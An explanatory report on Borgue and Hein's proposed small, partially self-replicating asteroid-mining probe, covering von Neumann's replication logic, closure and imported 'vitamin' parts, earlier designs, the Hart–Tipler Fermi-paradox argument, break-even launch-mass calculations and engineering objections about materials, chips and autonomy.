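# Borgue and Hein's near-term self-replicating space probe, its feasibility and its bearing on the Fermi paradox

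## What a self-replicating probe is, and why its feasibility matters

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from material it finds in space. Nobody has built one. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein proposed a small version that they think engineers could build with existing or near-term technology. Both wrote for the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, a volunteer-based London organisation that works towards interstellar flight. Their probe would weigh under 100 kg, mine asteroids and print the mechanical parts for each copy, which make up about 70% of its mass. The electronics and solar cells would come from Earth. They concluded that small, partially self-replicating probes are feasible in the near term, that one could fly within ten years, and that the approach becomes worthwhile on missions that need more than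 roughly a dozen spacecraft. They judged full self-replication to be beyond the AI and 3D printing of 2020.

Self-replicating probes could multiply exponentially. An agency that wants a thousand ordinary probes has to build and launch all of them, but if each probe can copy itself once per cycle, a single launch produces more than a thousand after ten cycles. Because of this growth, their feasibility matters beyond practical uses such as asteroid mining. If such probes can work, one civilization could fill the Galaxy with them, which makes it puzzling that we see none here.

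### Von Neumann's machine

Many writers call such spacecraft von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-copying machines after the Second World War. He had to answer the objection that a machine seems to need a description of itself to make a copy. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

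Von Neumann's way out was to use one description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a text to duplicate without interpreting it. His machine has four parts:

- a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies;
- a copier, which duplicates any description;
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order;
- a stored description, on a tape, of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

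Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, write the constructor's job like a chemical reaction:

$$I_b + M_a \to M_b$$

Machine $M_a$, given the instructions $I_b$, produces machine $M_b$. Reproduction is the special case in which the instructions describe the builder. It goes like this:

1. The controller feeds the tape to the constructor, which builds a second constructor, copier and controller. This offspring is complete except that its tape is blank.
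2. The controller feeds the same tape to the copier, which writes the contents onto the blank tape.
3. The controller switches the offspring on.

The tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, so there is no regress, and the offspring has everything it needs to repeat the process. Living cells do something very similar when they read their DNA to make proteins and also copy all of it for their daughter cells.

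*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, describes the physical self-replicating machine that von Neumann had in mind. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against its instruction tape, throws it back if it is the wrong one, and joins the right ones together until it has built a duplicate of itself.

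Von Neumann described that machine only informally. His formal proof concerns patterns on an abstract, infinite grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern on this grid can act as a general-purpose computer and can build any machine that can be made from the available kinds of parts, and can therefore build itself. Such patterns are large. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes one with a body of 80 by 400 squares and a tail of instructions 150,000 squares long.

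This settles the logical question but leaves the engineering question almost entirely open. On the chessboard, the right signals turn a blank square into any working part, so the model leaves out mining ore, smelting it and supplying energy. The physical version also leaves out making the parts, because, as Freitas and Gilbreath point out, it supplies them ready-made. Von Neumann himself saw that this could make replication trivial, since a robot could count as reproducing if it only inserted a fuse into another robot that was otherwise complete.

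Freitas replies that a machine relying on a stockroom can still count as self-replicating, since people also need a very particular environment, with air, water and food, to reproduce. That seems right, but it makes self-replication a matter of degree, depending on how much the machine does and how much its surroundings do for it. According to Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of their history of self-replicating machines, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything a replicator needs from outside itself. He thought that a replicator's autonomy depended on how complex that frame had to be. An asteroid is a very poor frame because it offers metal, rock and sometimes ice and carbon compounds, but no ready-made parts such as motors.

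### Closure and vitamins

Freitas and Gilbreath use the engineering term closure to ask whether a system can provide all the materials, parts and assembly techniques that its own operation requires. For a spacecraft, a numerical measure is convenient, so in this report closure means the fraction of its own parts, by mass, that the system can make.

Someone has to supply any parts the probe can't make. These parts are called vitamins, after the substances an animal needs in small amounts but can't produce itself. Microchips are the usual example. A probe that depends on vitamins is only partially self-replicating, because it can make copies only until the stock from home runs out. Closure by mass can make such a design look more self-sufficient than it is. Chips weigh very little, so a probe with 95% closure may depend on its supplier as much as one with 70%.

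### Designs before 2020

Freitas aimed for complete closure at another star. His probe, REPRO, is an enlarged version of Daedalus, an uncrewed fusion-powered ship that the British Interplanetary Society designed to fly past Barnard's star. REPRO would stop there after about 50 years and set down a 443-tonne "seed" on a small moon of a giant planet. Over 500 years, the seed would grow into a factory of 346,000 tonnes, which would build one new starship over the next 500 years. The starship would weigh 10.7 million tonnes including its fuel, which balloon-borne plants would collect from the planet's atmosphere.

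The detour through a factory looks wasteful until one works out the alternative. If the seed started on the starship straight away, with only the machines it had brought, the job would take 390,000 years. So Freitas has it make more of its own machinery first, with mass growing as

$$M(t) = M_s e^{Xt}$$

where $M_s$ is the mass of the seed and $X$ is about 1.3% a year. That is a doubling every 52 years or so, which is slow by the standards of industry, and five centuries of it multiply the seed nearly 800 times.

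REPRO also gives some idea of how much harder it is to replicate from raw rock than from ready-made parts. By Freitas's figures, the factory must process about 60 billion tonnes of ore to build a 560,000-tonne ship, excluding fuel, or more than 100,000 kg of rock for each kilogram of product. About two-thirds of that ore is needed for molybdenum alone, which the design uses by the tens of thousands of tonnes but which makes up less than two parts per million of the assumed rock. The total is probably too high, since Freitas adds up the ore for each element separately and the same rock could yield several. Even so, the figures suggest that closure is much easier for a machine made of iron and nickel than for one that needs a wide range of elements.

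Freitas offered REPRO as a demonstration of plausibility and said outright that it was not a blueprint. He estimated many of these masses by scaling from industry on Earth, such as the output of power shovels and bulldozers, and he estimated the seed's composition from US consumption of each element in the 1970s. REPRO's computers had to be at least ten times as complex as those of Daedalus, which already called for "lateral thinking and intuition".

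The NASA study team, which met in the summer of 1980, proposed an automated factory on the Moon that would start from a 100-ton seed, grow by using lunar soil and sunlight, and eventually produce further seeds. In the design described by Freitas and Zachary (1981), mining robots strip the soil from a ring-shaped pit, paving robots melt soil into basalt slabs for the factory to stand on, and three production sectors extract the chemical elements, make parts and assemble them. The remaining subsystems are a network of radio beacons, a computer and a power plant. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly expect to land that much. The book also describes a later lunar concept by the roboticist Gregory Chirikjian, with a starting package of only five to ten metric tons that contains two robots, a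 small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels. People would direct the construction remotely.

Freitas and Zachary wrote that von Neumann's theory alone was not enough to support such a proposal. They said a credible design should use technology that a dedicated programme could conceivably deliver within two decades, and should be detailed enough for calculations of mass and energy flow and at least a preliminary analysis of closure. They thought a lunar factory could meet this standard, but four decades later nobody has built one.

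*Hierarchical assembly of a self-replicating spacecraft* (Langford, Ghassaei and colleagues, 2017) proposes making the spacecraft simpler to copy. An ordinary spacecraft contains thousands of unique parts, each with its own materials and manufacturing process. Langford and colleagues reduced these to 13 types of standard part that a robot can snap together and take apart again, much as living things build a huge range of proteins from a small set of amino acids. About 100,000 such parts would fit in a 3U CubeSat, a satellite roughly the size of a loaf of bread, and would be enough for more than a hundred assemblers, each able to build others. They tested representative subsystems in simulation. Because the parts are made before launch, they are in effect von Neumann's sea of parts. The design shows how assembly might work, but not how a probe would make the 13 types of part from an asteroid.

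In 2020, Borgue and Hein argued that the large designs of the 1980s had no concrete system architecture that would demonstrate feasibility. They also argued that later architectures, such as Chirikjian's, did not rest on current technology, and that Langford and colleagues had not considered local resources or how the mission would operate. They saw that nobody had worked out how much of a whole probe, from mining to radio, could copy itself with the technology of the day. This criticism is a little harsh on Freitas, who gave masses and power needs for thirteen kinds of robot, although he scaled the masses from bulldozers and did not have a full design. Borgue and Hein thought the question was worth asking again because 3D printing lets one machine make many kinds of part, and because spacecraft had become small enough that there was much less to copy.

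### The Hart–Tipler argument

Outside engineering, self-replicating probes matter mainly because of the Fermi paradox, which is that other civilizations seem to have had the opportunity to arise and spread, yet we see no sign of them. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) started from the observation, which he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He explained this by arguing that there are probably none elsewhere in the Galaxy either.

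Hart's argument depends mainly on an estimate of travel time. Suppose a civilization sends expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, the resulting colonies send out their own, and the ships move at a tenth of the speed of light. With no pauses, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waits about as long as a voyage takes before it launches again, the time roughly doubles. The Galaxy is around 10 billion years old, so others would have had ample time to get here unless they set out within the last 2 million years. Hart thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had started so late. He also thought it was not enough to say that aliens might prefer to stay at home, since that explanation has to hold for every civilization throughout its history.

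Hart's travellers were living settlers. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced them with self-replicating machines. Ornstein noted in a reply, *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), that this avoids both the cost of keeping colonists alive and the problem of their fragility. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, Tipler points out that the home civilization need only build a few probes, enough for one to succeed in copying itself at another star. Reaching the rest of the Galaxy then costs that civilization nothing more. Tipler allowed 300 million years for this, which is far longer than Hart did but only about 3% of the Galaxy's age.

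Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If other technological civilizations have arisen in the Galaxy, at least some had the means for interstellar travel many millions of years ago.
2. Such a civilization can build self-replicating probes that work at other stars. **(This premise needs replicating probes to be buildable.)**
3. At least one of these civilizations would launch them.
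4. Once launched, the probes would reach every part of the Galaxy in a time that is short compared with its age: about 650,000 years at a tenth of light speed, or perhaps twice that with pauses.
5. If probes had reached the Solar System, we would have noticed them or their works.
6. We have noticed nothing of the kind.
7. Therefore no other technological civilization has arisen in the Galaxy.

Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument, especially the third and fifth. Tipler treated the second as close to inevitable. In a passage quoted by Taylor and Dorin, he wrote that any species that engages in interstellar communication would "eventually develop a self-replicating universal constructor". In 1980 he could cite von Neumann's proof, but a proof about patterns on a grid only weakly supports a claim about mining and manufacturing in another star system. Engineering evidence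 would be much better, and Ellery (2019), in *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, appeals to it. Humans are developing the technology now, and Ellery argues from the Copernican principle, which holds that we should not assume we are special, that others would have done so too.

Borgue and Hein do not make this argument. They remark that a working self-replicating probe might have significant consequences, cite an estimate that such machines could spread millions of probes across the Milky Way in about half a million years, and then turn to the engineering. Their design also falls well short of what premise 2 requires. It runs on sunlight, stays inside the Solar System and stops copying itself when its supply of chips runs out. A probe at another star would have no supplier, so it would need a closure of essentially 100%.

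If premise 2 were false, Tipler's version of the argument would fail but Hart's would not, because Hart's does not depend on a self-replicating machine. A colony that builds its own starships is a replicating system in which people do the work that a probe would have to automate.

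## How the Borgue–Hein probe would work and when it would pay

Borgue and Hein listed the jobs a self-replicating probe has to do, such as mining, manufacturing, generating power and reporting to Earth, without deciding where in space it would do them. Then they looked at what the technology of 2020 could manage. Most of their design follows from their low opinion of the AI of the time.

### From weak AI to a solar-powered asteroid miner

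Borgue and Hein thought AI could not run mines and factories like those of Freitas's REPRO. They considered AI immature even at navigating, landing and controlling a spacecraft's orientation, and wrote that doing all this unaided would take something like artificial general intelligence. So people on Earth would do some of the work, including part of the navigation, and the system had to be small enough for them to supervise.

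This was too pessimistic about orientation, which spacecraft have controlled automatically for decades. Navigation may become automatic too. AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, plans a 2027 mission that would run "without a single command from the ground" after separating from its rocket (Wall 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). But running a mine and a workshop is harder than flying a spacecraft.

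A small system has room for very few machines, so each has to make many kinds of part and waste little material. 3D printing suits these needs, but printing in near-weightlessness was immature, so every part had to be simple. The printer's resolution limits how fine the details can be, and each piece has to fit inside its chamber. Borgue and Hein therefore preferred flat antenna panels to a dish several metres across, because the probe can print the panels one by one and join them together.

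Because its parts are simple, the probe would have to avoid planets and large moons. Landing on one and taking off again would need a lot of propellant and an additional propulsion system, and the printed parts would have to survive the stresses of a launch. Asteroids avoid these problems because their gravity is so weak, but the mining equipment would have to work in near-weightlessness, which is another reason to keep the probe small.

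Choosing asteroids also rules out nuclear power. Borgue and Hein put the concentration of radioactive material in asteroids at 0.1 to 0.35 parts per million, compared with about 2 parts per million for uranium alone on the Moon. At asteroid concentrations, a probe would have to process roughly 3,000 to 10,000 tonnes of rock to get one kilogram of radioactive material, and reactor fuel would still need enrichment. Nor could a probe mine plutonium-238, which powers the Voyager probes, because it is made in reactors.

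That leaves sunlight, which weakens from 1,374 watts per square metre near Earth to about 50 near Jupiter. The design's 18 m² of solar panels would receive only about 900 watts there and convert a fraction of that into electricity. The printer alone needs 50 watts. Between the stars there is practically no sunlight, so the probe has to stay in the Solar System.

### Bring or build

Borgue and Hein say the probe could, in principle, make all its systems. Asteroids contain the elements for semiconductors, and 3D printers for circuits and solar cells already exist. However, those printers weigh more than 100 kg, which is more than the whole probe, and they are complex machines that the probe would also have to copy. For replication, a machine must be able to make another machine like itself as well as the part. Printers for electronics cannot copy themselves, so the electronics come from Earth.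 Project RAMA, a 2017 study of how to turn asteroids into mechanical spacecraft, had already proposed bringing some parts from Earth.

By the same reasoning, Borgue and Hein chose a metal-clay printer as the main printer over a laser printer that fuses metal powder. They list the metal-clay printer at 5 kg and 50 watts. The laser printer makes strong parts and could use asteroid powder with little preparation, but it weighs over 100 kg, draws about a kilowatt, and needs a flow of gas to hold the powder down in near-weightlessness. The metal-clay printer squeezes out a paste of metal powder and organic binder. Heat then burns off the binder and fuses the metal. The resulting parts are rougher than laser-printed ones, shrink as they form, and are weaker in some directions than in others.

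They sorted the components like this:

| Module | Made from asteroid material | Brought from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Control, radio and instruments | Structures, connectors, antennas, amplifiers | Computers, chips, sensors, radios |
| Power | Supports for the solar array, connectors | Solar cells, electronics |
| Printer | Mechanical parts | Circuits, power cables, electrical parts of actuators |
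| Mining equipment | Mechanical parts | Circuits, power cables, electrical parts of actuators |
| Propulsion | Mechanical parts | Circuits, power cables, electrical parts of actuators |

### One copying cycle

The body of the probe would be about the size of a very large suitcase, with the mining equipment at the front, the printer in the middle, and the electronics, storage and thrusters at the back. One cycle would go roughly as follows:

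1. A robotic arm collects metal powder from the surface of a metallic asteroid. Borgue and Hein modelled it on the sampler of NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission, which uses high-pressure nitrogen to collect material. As an alternative or addition, the probe could fire a projectile into the surface, as Japan's Hayabusa2 did at the asteroid Ryugu.
2. The probe gets organic compounds for the binder from a carbon-rich asteroid. A heated drill with perforated walls extracts water, which can serve as propellant.
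3. The arm drops the material into an opening at the front, and the mining module processes it into metal clay.
4. The printer forms the parts, most of them flat plates, and heat hardens them.
5. The arm assembles the parts and puts them in the storage compartment.
6. The new probe receives a set of electronics and a roll of thin solar cells from the stock.

The probe would move between asteroids using resistojets, which heat a propellant electrically and expel it, and would gain speed by flying past planets. Each copy needs material from two kinds of asteroid, so the probe has to travel or store material to make even one copy.

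Borgue and Hein acknowledge that they gave up detail on the copying process to concentrate on the technologies. For example, they list no separate furnace for hardening the clay, and they do not say how long a cycle takes or whether the first probe shares its stock of spare electronics with its offspring. If it keeps the whole stock, it has to build every copy itself, one after another. If it shares the stock, its offspring can build copies too, and the number of probes doubles each round while the parts last. The total number of copies is the stock divided by what each copy needs in either case, so sharing speeds up the fleet's growth without changing its final size.

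### What the 70% consists of

Without its stock, the probe weighs 70 kg. Borgue and Hein count 47 kg as copied and 23 kg as brought from Earth, which is 67% closure and which they round to 70%. (In the first version of their preprint, Borgue and Hein wrote that the probe could replicate 70% of its "equipment". The revised version and the abstract of the Borgue and Hein journal article both refer to mass.)

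Of the 47 kg, 40 kg is mining equipment, 5 kg is the printer, and 2 kg is structural parts for the solar array and thrusters. So nearly everything the probe copies is copying equipment. Without that equipment, it would be an ordinary 25 kg exploration probe, with only 2 kg coming from an asteroid. Its closure would be 8%, compared with 67% for the whole machine.

The mass figures don't quite match the list of components. Borgue and Hein list the wiring and the electrical parts of actuators in the printer and mining equipment as brought from Earth, yet they count the full 45 kg of those two modules as copied. Conversely, they list antennas and some housings as printed but count the whole electronics module as brought. They also give 25 kg for the electronics module alone in one place, but elsewhere 23 kg has to cover the electronics, solar cells and thrusters together. These discrepancies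 of a few kilograms are large enough to determine whether replication saves anything.

### When replication saves launch mass

Borgue and Hein compare the cost of launching one replicating probe, with enough stock for its copies, and the cost of launching the same number of ordinary 25 kg probes. They present the result as a chart and four break-even numbers. One can reconstruct the comparison from their masses. If $N$ is the final number of probes, including the first, and $r$ is closure, the two launch masses are equal when

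$$70 + 70(1-r)(N-1) = 25N$$

On the left are the first probe and the parts that its $N-1$ copies need from Earth. Solving for the break-even number gives

$$N = \frac{70r}{70r-45}$$

The numerator is the mass that the probe copies, in kilograms, and the denominator is that mass minus the 45 kg of copying equipment. This equipment makes the replicating probe 45 kg heavier than an ordinary one, and each copy then saves a few kilograms. Below about 64% closure, a copy needs more than 25 kg from Earth, so launching ordinary probes always takes less mass.

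| Closure | Parts from Earth per copy | Saving per copy | Break-even, calculated | Break-even, Borgue and Hein | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (47 kg copied) | 23 kg | 2 kg | 23.5 | – | 8% |
| 70% | 21 kg | 4 kg | 12.3 | 17 | 16% |
| 75% | 17.5 kg | 7.5 kg | 7.0 | 7 | 30% |
| 80% | 14 kg | 11 kg | 5.1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 7 kg | 18 kg | 3.5 | 4 | 72% |

The calculation reproduces three of the four published numbers but gives about 12 at 70%, where Borgue and Hein have 17. Comparing the first probe plus stock for $n$ copies with only $n$ ordinary probes gives 17.5 at 70%, but about 9 and 6 at 75% and 80%, where they have 7 and 5. Twelve is probably the better number, since it fits the threshold of about a dozen probes in their abstract. With the unrounded 23 kg per copy, the break-even number is about 24.

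Rounding by 2 kg makes such a large difference because the design is so close to the 64% threshold. If wiring and actuator parts reduced the copied mass by a net 2 kg, from 47 kg to 45 kg, replication would never save any launch mass. The advantage also depends on the mass of the ordinary probe used for comparison, which is the replicating probe minus two modules. Its electronics draw only 17 watts, so it could probably work with much less than 18 m² of solar panels. Cutting its mass from 25 kg to 21 kg would remove the advantage even at the full 70%.

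Borgue and Hein note that raising closure from 70% to 75% helps a great deal while further increases help less, which they attribute mainly to the low mass of parts that are hard to copy, such as microchips. A simpler explanation is that the probe starts so close to the threshold that those five percentage points nearly double the mass each copy saves, from 4 kg to 7.5 kg.

Their figures for higher closure are also optimistic because they keep the probe at 70 kg, leaving out the mass of the machines needed to make more of its parts. Suppose the probe also carried a 100 kg electronics printer that could copy itself, reducing the parts needed from Earth to 14 kg per copy. Closure would rise to 92%, but the break-even number would be 14, slightly worse than for the original design.

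### How much money is at stake

Borgue and Hein assume a launch price of $14,000 per kilogram, typical of the Atlas V rocket. The price doesn't affect the break-even number, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison, but it determines how much money is saved. With 17 copies at 70% closure, or 18 probes in all, the replicating option launches 427 kg and the ordinary one 450 kg. The 23 kg difference saves about $320,000. For a hundred probes the saving is about $4.9 million, and it can't exceed 16% of the launch cost however large the fleet is.

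This saving has to be weighed against the cost of developing a spacecraft that mines, prints and assembles. Borgue and Hein leave out development costs because they depend heavily on which spacecraft are compared, but concede that a replicating probe might cost more to develop. It almost certainly would, and a saving of a few million dollars would not cover much of the difference. Cheaper launches would also reduce the saving.

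Seventeen copies need about 360 kg of stored parts, which is five times the mass of the probe and is not included in the design's "under 100 kg". Unless a separate craft carries the parts, the first probe has to carry them from asteroid to asteroid, and the same amount of propellant would change its speed by only about a sixth as much as it would without them.

Replication looks much better if the mission is to put mining and manufacturing equipment on many asteroids. Borgue and Hein compared replicating probes with ordinary explorers, which don't need a drill or a printer. An agency that wanted this equipment on each asteroid would otherwise have to launch 70 kg each time, whereas a copy needs only 21 to 23 kg from Earth. Replication would then save launch mass from the second probe onwards, and the total saving would approach two-thirds or a little more as the number of probes grew. The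 design therefore makes more sense for building up industry in space than for exploration, the purpose its designers gave it.

Borgue returned to the economics in a June 2021 conference talk with Massimo Panarotto of Chalmers University of Technology, *An economic analysis of near-term self-replicating probes for space exploration* (Borgue and Panarotto, 2021). They used a model of monetary value and ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. They varied the probe's weight, its closure, and the time it spends travelling and gathering material. Adding time matters because a fleet that takes decades to build itself may be worth less than one that arrives at once, even if it is cheaper to launch. They concluded that some designs are economically feasible and beneficial, but their abstract contains no figures, so it provides little reason to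 revise the estimate above.

### The roadmap and the ten-year claim

Borgue and Hein also describe how later probes could overcome the first one's limits. Smaller 3D printers for electronics and solar cells would raise closure without adding much mass, and printers capable of finer detail might eventually copy themselves. Better AI could let probes run larger operations and land on planets and moons. It could also maintain a "digital twin", a software model that tracks the probe's condition and helps it repair faults before they become serious. A probe with better mining equipment could collect radioactive material on planets and moons. If it also had efficient reactors and equipment to enrich the fuel, it could then leave the Solar System.

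This roadmap partly returns to the older designs. Borgue and Hein expect better AI to allow probes weighing hundreds of tonnes that carry enough machinery to make every component.

Borgue and Hein were more definite about the first step, which they estimated would be possible within ten years, by about 2030. They gave no budget or development schedule to support that date. Because they said only that a launch was possible by then, the lack of one would not strictly refute them. They thought this first step would be an important technology demonstration even if the savings were limited.

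There is little sign of progress toward building the probe so far. In November 2026 the Initiative for Interstellar Studies' *von Neumann AI Probe* project page listed the preprint among its publications but mentioned no hardware or planned launch. According to *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptable spacecraft, astronauts can now print metal on the International Space Station, but they use feedstock launched from Earth. A demonstration of a single step, such as printing a bracket from asteroid metal, might be possible by 2030 if someone paid for it soon, but a complete copying cycle by then looks very unlikely.

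## Objections that such probes cannot be built, and the replies

Most critics have in mind the interstellar probe of the Hart–Tipler argument, which has to make every part of itself, without help, after a very long flight. Some of their points also apply to the Borgue–Hein probe, although it needs to make only plain metal parts from asteroid material, gets its chips from Earth and never leaves the Solar System.

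### Raw materials

Peter Marinko, a metallurgist in Uppsala with a career in industrial process engineering, thinks most discussions skip the hardest step, turning rock into usable material. In *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, published on Centauri Dreams in July 2026, Marinko (2026) accepts that physics allows such probes but doubts that anyone could pack the necessary industry into one. The essay drew many replies. Three days after it appeared, Marinko (2026) answered them in *What the Comments Taught Me* and conceded some points.

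Marinko's first objection is that the ore would be hard to concentrate. On Earth, processing plants let heavy grains sink or float particles in water, but an asteroid has almost no gravity and no liquid water. Magnets and electric fields could sort the grains, but Marinko notes that nobody has shown this at industrial scale in weightlessness, and that both methods work badly on fine dust that clings together. Readers replied that a factory could spin to create artificial gravity, and that some asteroids contain metallic nickel-iron, which a magnet can pick out.

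Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa who is developing self-replicating machines for the Moon, proposes a better answer for metals in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022). In the carbonyl process, carbon monoxide reacts with a metal to form a volatile compound, which leaves the rock behind and later releases the metal in pure form. Nickel reacts at 55°C and 1 bar, roughly the air pressure at sea level, while iron needs 175°C and 100 bar. Because the separation is chemical, the process doesn't require gravity, water or melting. But it needs a pressure vessel and a supply of carbon monoxide, which the Borgue–Hein design doesn't include.

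Marinko conceded that carbon is not scarce in space after a reader pointed out that carbon-rich meteorites contain 3–5% organic matter, but he maintained that a probe would still have to concentrate it. Borgue and Hein's small probe would face this problem because it needs an organic binder for its metal clay. If binder made up a tenth of the clay, the 47 kg of printed parts in each copy would take about 5 kg of it, and the probe would have to process at least 100 to 170 kg of rock. It would then have to turn tarry organic matter into a binder that flows well and burns off cleanly, a step they don't describe.

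Furnaces are a harder problem because a furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, and making that lining takes a furnace. Readers suggested melting metal with an induction coil while magnetic forces suspend it, so that it touches no container. Marinko accepted this for melting and casting nickel-iron, but pointed out that a crucible also keeps heat in. A suspended one-kilogram ball of iron at its melting point would radiate roughly 2 kilowatts, assuming its surface emits about 30% as much as a perfect radiator.

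Levitation doesn't help with metal that is chemically bound to oxygen, because extracting it requires a hot, reactive chamber, which needs a lining. Marinko himself suggested a possible way around this. The Swedish company Höganäs reduces iron oxide to powder without melting it, and manufacturers can then press and heat the powder into finished parts. But this process also requires long, lined furnaces. One reader with industrial experience thought engineers could solve the lining problem in a decade or two, and Marinko called that a fair estimate.

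The small probe avoids most of this because it starts from metal rather than oxide and hardens its clay below the melting point. But the probe and every copy still need a furnace. If the furnace lining came from Earth, it would add to the parts each copy needs from the stock. Even a couple of kilograms would matter because the design saves so little launch mass per copy.

Marinko was firmest about the difficulty of making clean steel. One reader proposed melting iron and rock together in weightlessness, expecting the iron to gather in the middle with the molten rock around it as insulation. Marinko replied that the two might freeze together. Steelmakers work hard to keep specks of oxide out of steel, because a speck a thousandth of a millimetre across can start a crack in a loaded bearing. He was willing to assume abundant solar energy, but wrote that it would heat the rock without making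 the steel clean. The reader answered that freezing metal tends to push impurities out. This is true of many dissolved impurities, but freezing may not remove solid specks already trapped in the melt.

A few specks would hardly matter in the flat plates that make up most of the small probe's printed parts, but they would matter more in its robotic arm and drill. Borgue and Hein count the mechanical parts of both as printed, and these presumably include bearings and gears. Metal clay shrinks and comes out rough, so the probe might need to bring those parts from Earth as well.

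Nearly all wire insulation on Earth is plastic, and so depends on a petrochemical industry. Glass, ceramic and mica also insulate, but Marinko objects that they are heavy and brittle and need different processes to apply them to thin wire. Readers suggested making methane from asteroid carbon and water and then turning it into plastics, or embedding bare wires in ceramic. Ellery would use silicone, which a factory can make from silicon, carbon monoxide and hydrogen while recycling the hydrochloric acid that the reactions need. These routes are credible, but each adds machines that a full replicator must also copy. The small probe avoids this problem by bringing its cables from Earth.

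Marinko asked his critics for a process flowsheet that follows iron from meteorite rock to finished machine parts without supplies from Earth. Ellery's published reactions, with their temperatures and recycling loops, provide part of this. A flowsheet would also need the quantities at each step, the energy each step takes and the mass of the equipment.

### The last few percent

Marinko notes that the NASA study of 1980 assumed that a replicator could make roughly 90–96% of itself. He objects that the remaining few percent are the hardest parts to make: chips, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. A chip factory needs tens of thousands of specialised inputs, and he thinks shrinking one to fit in a probe "may be the entire problem". A reader from the electronics industry agreed that chips were by far the biggest hurdle.

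Borgue and Hein avoid the problem by sending the chips with the probe. Another reader, Alex Tolley, suggested a similar approach for interstellar travel, in which a factory ship goes from star to star and builds probes that can't copy themselves. Marinko liked the idea but said Tolley had conceded his point, because the number of copies is still limited to the stock of vitamins divided by the amount each copy needs. At 23 kg per copy, a stock of 230 kg is enough for ten Borgue–Hein probes, which is adequate for exploring asteroids.

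Relying on a carried stock is impractical for filling a galaxy. Even if a probe could make everything except one gram of chips, putting a copy at each of 100 billion stars would take 100,000 tonnes of chips, all of which the home civilization would have to make and send. Tipler's argument depends on the home civilization paying for only a few probes, so 99.99% closure isn't enough for it.

A reader, Randy Chung, proposed that the probe should build crude tools first and use them to make better ones, as people did. A factory growing 1% a day would double in size every 70 days. Marinko took this seriously but replied that people had concentrated ores, water and air, and that a factory that imports its last 1% stops growing when the imports run out. He has started Project Hephaistos, a design study of a virtual probe, to find out how far one could get. He plans to publish a list of every part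 the probe can't make, with its mass, and a second list of the problems he has set aside.

Ellery wants to replace the difficult parts with cruder ones that a probe can print. He reasons that mining robots, pumps, 3D printers and assembly arms are all arrangements of electric motors under electronic control. A machine that can print motors and electronics from local materials should therefore be able to make the rest.

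Ellery's group has made progress on motors, but slowly. He once told Live Science, in *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, that he expected a fully printed motor within months, although the magnetic field from his printed coils was "quite weak". In 2022 the group's prototype still had wound coils. By 2025 they had printed all the parts, according to *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025). The rotor was plastic filled with iron particles, the permanent magnets came from a printer that glues powder together, and the coils were layers of copper. People assembled the motor by hand. It ran, but poorly, because the group couldn't pack the coils tightly enough.

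Fabbaloo's *MIT Engineers 3D Print Fully Functional Electric Motor* (2026) reports that engineers at MIT have since printed a working motor on a specialised machine that handles four materials in one job. Printing a motor therefore now looks solvable, but printing one from asteroid material, on a printer that can also print itself, is much harder.

Electronics are further behind. Ellery proposes vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors, because they need only a few materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass. But tubes are bulky, and Ellery and Eiben point out in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019) that even a modest processor has 2,200 logic gates. They propose saving space by wiring the tubes as small neural networks, each built for one task. They demonstrated a circuit with two artificial neurons that steered a desktop robot around obstacles, but it did not contain printed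 tubes, which the group still had not made when Ellery published his 2022 paper.

A spacecraft would need far more than two neurons. Ellery himself thinks that an interstellar probe must be intelligent enough to plan, learn and form hypotheses, and no plausible collection of printed tubes could run such software. His approach might supply motor controllers and simple radios, which would considerably reduce the mass of vitamins. The main computer would still need chips, so a full replicator would have to carry a chip factory, or someone would have to find a simpler way to make chips.

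### Autonomy

The objection that AI is too immature, the first constraint Borgue and Hein listed, has weakened the most since 2020. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Carmakers have also tested humanoid robots in their factories.

A self-replicating probe would need to be very reliable or able to recover well from mistakes. If building a copy took a hundred operations in a row, each with a 99% chance of success, and any failure ended the attempt, little more than one attempt in three would succeed. Mistakes are harder to recover from on an asteroid, where a dropped part drifts away, than in a car factory, where someone can pick it up. No robot, with or without human help, has yet mined material in space, refined it, made parts from it and assembled them into a machine.

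Power also limits the AI that the small probe can carry. Its electronics draw 17 watts, while a single AI chip in a data centre draws several hundred, so its most capable AI would have to stay on Earth and send instructions. A signal's round trip to the main asteroid belt takes roughly half an hour to an hour, which is tolerable for work that can be paused. Better AI therefore helps the small probe even if all of it stays on Earth, because it can replace many of the human supervisors.

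An interstellar probe can't be controlled from Earth, because a signal takes more than eight years to reach even the nearest star and return. Every copy would need its intelligence on board, and therefore good chips. Progress in AI software doesn't remove that requirement.

### Ageing and copying errors

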